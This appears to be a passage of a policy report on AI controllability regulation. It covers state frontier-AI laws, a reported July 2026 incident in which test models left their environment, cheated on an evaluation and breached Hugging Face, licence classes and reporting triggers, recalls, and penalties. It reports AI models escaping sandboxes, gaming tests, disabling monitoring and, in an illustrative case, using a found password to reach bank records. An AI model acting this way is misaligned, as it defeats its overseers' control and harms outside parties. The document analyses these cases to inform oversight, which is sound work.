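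The states mostly receive developers' own accounts of their risks. California has no fixed testing requirements and doesn't require a kill switch, although the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Illinois goes further with its audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. But an auditor could presumably confirm that a developer follows its own framework without watching anyone stop a model.

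None of the three laws would apply to the payroll firm, because it trains no models. They could supply a controllability scheme with offices to receive reports, a definition of the largest developers and, in Illinois, a market for auditors. The states would still have to add the classes, the tests and operators' duties.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test and obtained information that raised their scores. The breach was serious but did limited immediate harm.

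| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face's live systems took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they were |
| 19 July | OpenAI began to investigate what its models had done |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its models were behind the breach |
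| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed this publicly |

The May date comes from OpenAI's own technical report, as described in Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates of the internal investigation come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore did not cover the decision to continue in May.

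OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth explains that the California and New York laws require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, though California's also covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt in July, and New York's law was not yet in force. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, says that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor weakened it after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

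The legal action that followed relied on older powers. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

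In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, that it has published a detailed report, and that it has cooperated with the attorney general. The court has not yet ruled.

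### What a class system would have changed

A controllability law would have covered OpenAI's unreleased models by regulating the test environment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that the environment was not truly sealed, because OpenAI had allowed the models to connect to another service. An OpenAI employee said that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. Either would have been grounds for refusing to approve a Class 4 test, and an inspector could have found both without knowing which flaw the models would later use.

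An inspector might still have approved the environment. OpenAI described it as highly isolated, and an inspector who knew it less well than OpenAI did could have agreed.

A reclassification trigger in May would probably have made more difference. If the law had treated every escape from a closed test environment as a trigger, harmful or not, OpenAI would have had to suspend the evaluation about six weeks before the attack. But the trigger would have worked only if the company had reported an escape that had hurt nobody and that some of its staff regarded as familiar. The employee told Booth that models had broken out before and that the company always tried to fix the weaknesses they had used.

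A shorter reporting deadline would have achieved little. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, so such a deadline would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. The delay came earlier, when nobody at OpenAI had noticed what the models were doing. The licence should therefore limit how long a developer can take to notice a failure, as well as how long it can take to report it.

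### When the example agent's class must change

Suppose the payroll firm has removed the feature that made the example agent's copies restart one another. The firm has held a Class 3 licence for a year without trouble, and the authority has moved the agent to Class 2. The triggers and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Event | What the firm must do | Deadline | Effect on the class |
|---|---|---|---|
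| The developer offers a new model version | Repeat the tests on a copy of the system | Before switching | None if the results are as good |
| The firm wants to add a permission or more copies | Apply for a new assessment | Before the change | Class 3 if the firm goes ahead without approval |
| Blocked attempts to exceed permissions double within a week | Investigate and send the logs to the authority | 7 days | None until the authority decides |
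| A stop drill fails | Revoke the agent's credentials and report the failure | At once, then 72 hours | Class 3 |
| The agent acts on a system it has no permission to use | Stop every copy, warn the system's owner and notify the authority | At once, then 24 hours | Class 3 |

A move to Class 3 also suspends the agent, because the firm lacks the licence that Class 3 requires. Neither side has to argue first about whether the failure was serious enough. An official can restore the agent to Class 2 within days if the alarm was false.

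The third trigger uses a rate because single attempts are too common to report individually. At 17 workarounds a day, one firm would file about 6,200 notices a year, and officials would soon stop reading them.

Suppose a copy of the agent finds a password on a Friday night and uses it to open a customer's bank records. The monitor raises an alarm at 23:20, and the employee on duty stops all twenty copies within a minute. The firm must warn the customer at once and notify the authority by 23:20 on Saturday. A fuller report, with the cloud provider's logs, could follow within 72 hours of the alarm. Meanwhile, the staff the firm must keep for this purpose run the payroll by hand.

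Part of this response could be automatic. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control. These are interventions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like trading halts in a falling market. The proposal concerns catastrophes, but the payroll firm could use the same idea on a small scale by having a separate program revoke all credentials whenever a copy uses one that isn't on the list. A false alarm would delay some maintenance for an hour, which the firm can tolerate.

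Gruetzemacher also argues that responders should remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the original danger returns. Before restarting the agent, the firm should change the password, search its files for other passwords and find out why the agent used the one it did. It should then repeat the forbidden-resource test and run only five copies of the agent for the first month. If the firm can't explain the agent's behaviour, the agent should stay in Class 3.

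### Recall

A suspension stops one operator's system, while a recall withdraws a version of a model from everyone who uses it. If the model's developer discovers that a new version sometimes ignores corrections, it should tell every operator and the authority within 24 hours. Each operator would then return to the last certified version or stop its system, and confirm this within 72 hours. Developers would have to keep the previous version available, though many would otherwise retire it to save computing power.

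A recall can itself cause harm. If 3,000 firms run agents on the same version, stopping them all at once could delay wages, deliveries and hospital bookings. The authority could set deadlines by the severity of the possible harm, so that agents capable of serious harm stop within a day and a tool that drafts newsletters has a month. It could also let an agent keep running with read-only access.

### Unreleased models, open weights and foreign developers

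An authority may not know that an internal model exists, because the model isn't on sale. California and Illinois require summaries of internal risks, but developers choose what to include, so the authority should compare the summaries with the forecasts filed before training and with data centre operators' reports of large training runs. European law may also have a gap, since Constantin reports that the EU's rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the July breach.

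An authority can ask hosting sites to take down published weights and order known operators to stop using them, but nobody can recall the copies on private computers. The duties therefore have to apply before publication. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for six months, when it can still withdraw the model, and then publish the weights if no trigger has occurred. This would delay people who use open-weight models for good purposes. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the July attack with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

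If a foreign developer refuses to admit inspectors, the authority can still test the model and inspect its local operators. It can also treat any claim that only the developer could prove as unproven. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials someone to fine. If the provider has no local representative or assets, the realistic sanction is to suspend the local operators' licences, even though the operators may have done nothing wrong.

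### Who may stop a model

The bills now before American legislators differ mainly in who has to prove what before a model is stopped. Anthropic's draft federal bill relies on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an evaluator that finds a catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington, who could block the model only if it threatened at least $1 billion in damage, or death or injury to 50 or more people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

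A judge would protect developers from careless or politically motivated officials, and a high threshold would assure most companies that the power will never affect them. But the draft is lenient by default, because the model stays in use unless the government proves its case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show that the risk was imminent. In most American civil cases, the party that sues must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If the judge applied that standard to whether a catastrophe would follow, the department would lose a case in which the probability was 30%, even though the catastrophe would do far more harm than a delayed release.

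Timing is a further weakness, because the 72 hours begin only when the assessment ends, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The government also could not have used this power on the basis of the July incident's damage alone, which was far below the threshold. Under a controllability law, the court could instead decide whether the developer had shown that it could stop the model, which a failed drill would settle more easily than any forecast of a catastrophe.

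Safety advocates consider Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, under which evaluators would need a licence. An authority can refuse or withdraw a licence if an evaluator's work is poor, whereas a register may be little more than a list of names. But licensing could worsen the shortage of evaluators, at least at first. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company has said it will rewrite the wording.

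California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would regulate the pace of AI development. Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* (4 December 2026) announces the bill, and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the fullest account. Leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how they divide computing power between safety work and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company may devote to AI that builds more capable AI, and would make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

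The waiting period is a strict default for internal use, where the July incident happened, and does not depend on a court finding a catastrophe first. The cap is easier to get around because it limits a share of a company's computing power. If the cap were 20%, a company that doubled its total computing power could double its work on self-improving AI. Becker says the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but has not named them. The bill would therefore leave out the payroll firm. The reports, as described, would not show whether anyone could stop the models.

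Other Californian proposals come closer to testing control. A package that lawmakers presented in December would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the Assure Act would place such auditors inside these companies. An auditor on the premises could ask for a shutdown drill on any day. Auditors who work beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to fail them, so the state should rotate the auditors.

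### Penalties and the incentive to hide incidents

A firm that reports an incident may lose its licence for weeks, while a firm that stays silent may lose nothing. Let *R* be the cost of reporting, *q* the probability that the authority discovers a hidden incident, and *H* everything the firm would then lose. A firm that cares only about money will report if

*R* < *q* × *H*, or equivalently *H* > *R* / *q*

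Suppose that reporting the bank-records incident costs the payroll firm €40,000 in lost work and extra staff, and that the authority discovers one hidden incident in ten. Concealment is then more expensive than reporting, on average, only if being caught costs the firm more than €400,000. If the authority also fines the firm €60,000 for the incident itself, the cost of reporting (*R*) rises to €100,000 and the cost of being caught (*H*) has to exceed €1 million. Punishing incidents more severely can therefore make firms less willing to report them.

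Raising *q* works better. If random checks against the cloud provider's logs, together with reports from employees and victims, uncovered four in ten hidden incidents, the original €400,000 would fall to €100,000. Illinois has moved in this direction by strengthening internal whistleblowing and creating a way for the public to report critical incidents.

The state penalties look small by this measure. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000, which outweighs the cost of reporting only if reporting costs less than that. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Such a slowdown surely costs far more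 than $100,000. California's penalty of $2,500 per violation would total $200,000 for 80 incidents if the court counted each incident as one violation, though it might count differently. The profits the state wants OpenAI to give up could be much larger.

OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, but this is weak evidence that companies will report voluntarily. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI's role might have become public anyway. California's complaint also cites OpenAI's later disclosures about agents that disabled monitoring. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. But if publishing a report protected companies from being sued, even a careless developer could avoid liability by publishing one.

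American pilots who accidentally break a rule generally escape a fine or suspension if they report it to a confidential system within ten days, unless the violation was a crime. An AI authority could likewise waive the fine for an operator that reports on time and hands over complete logs. The operator would still have to compensate its victims, and its agent would stay suspended until the fault was fixed.

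Criminal penalties could discourage people from reporting incidents. Under S. 5493, the Senate bill to ban superintelligence, a reckless violation can lead to prison, so an engineer who reports an AI system's escape might be confessing to a crime. A controllability law should reserve prison for people who conceal an incident, for example by deleting the logs after an alarm.
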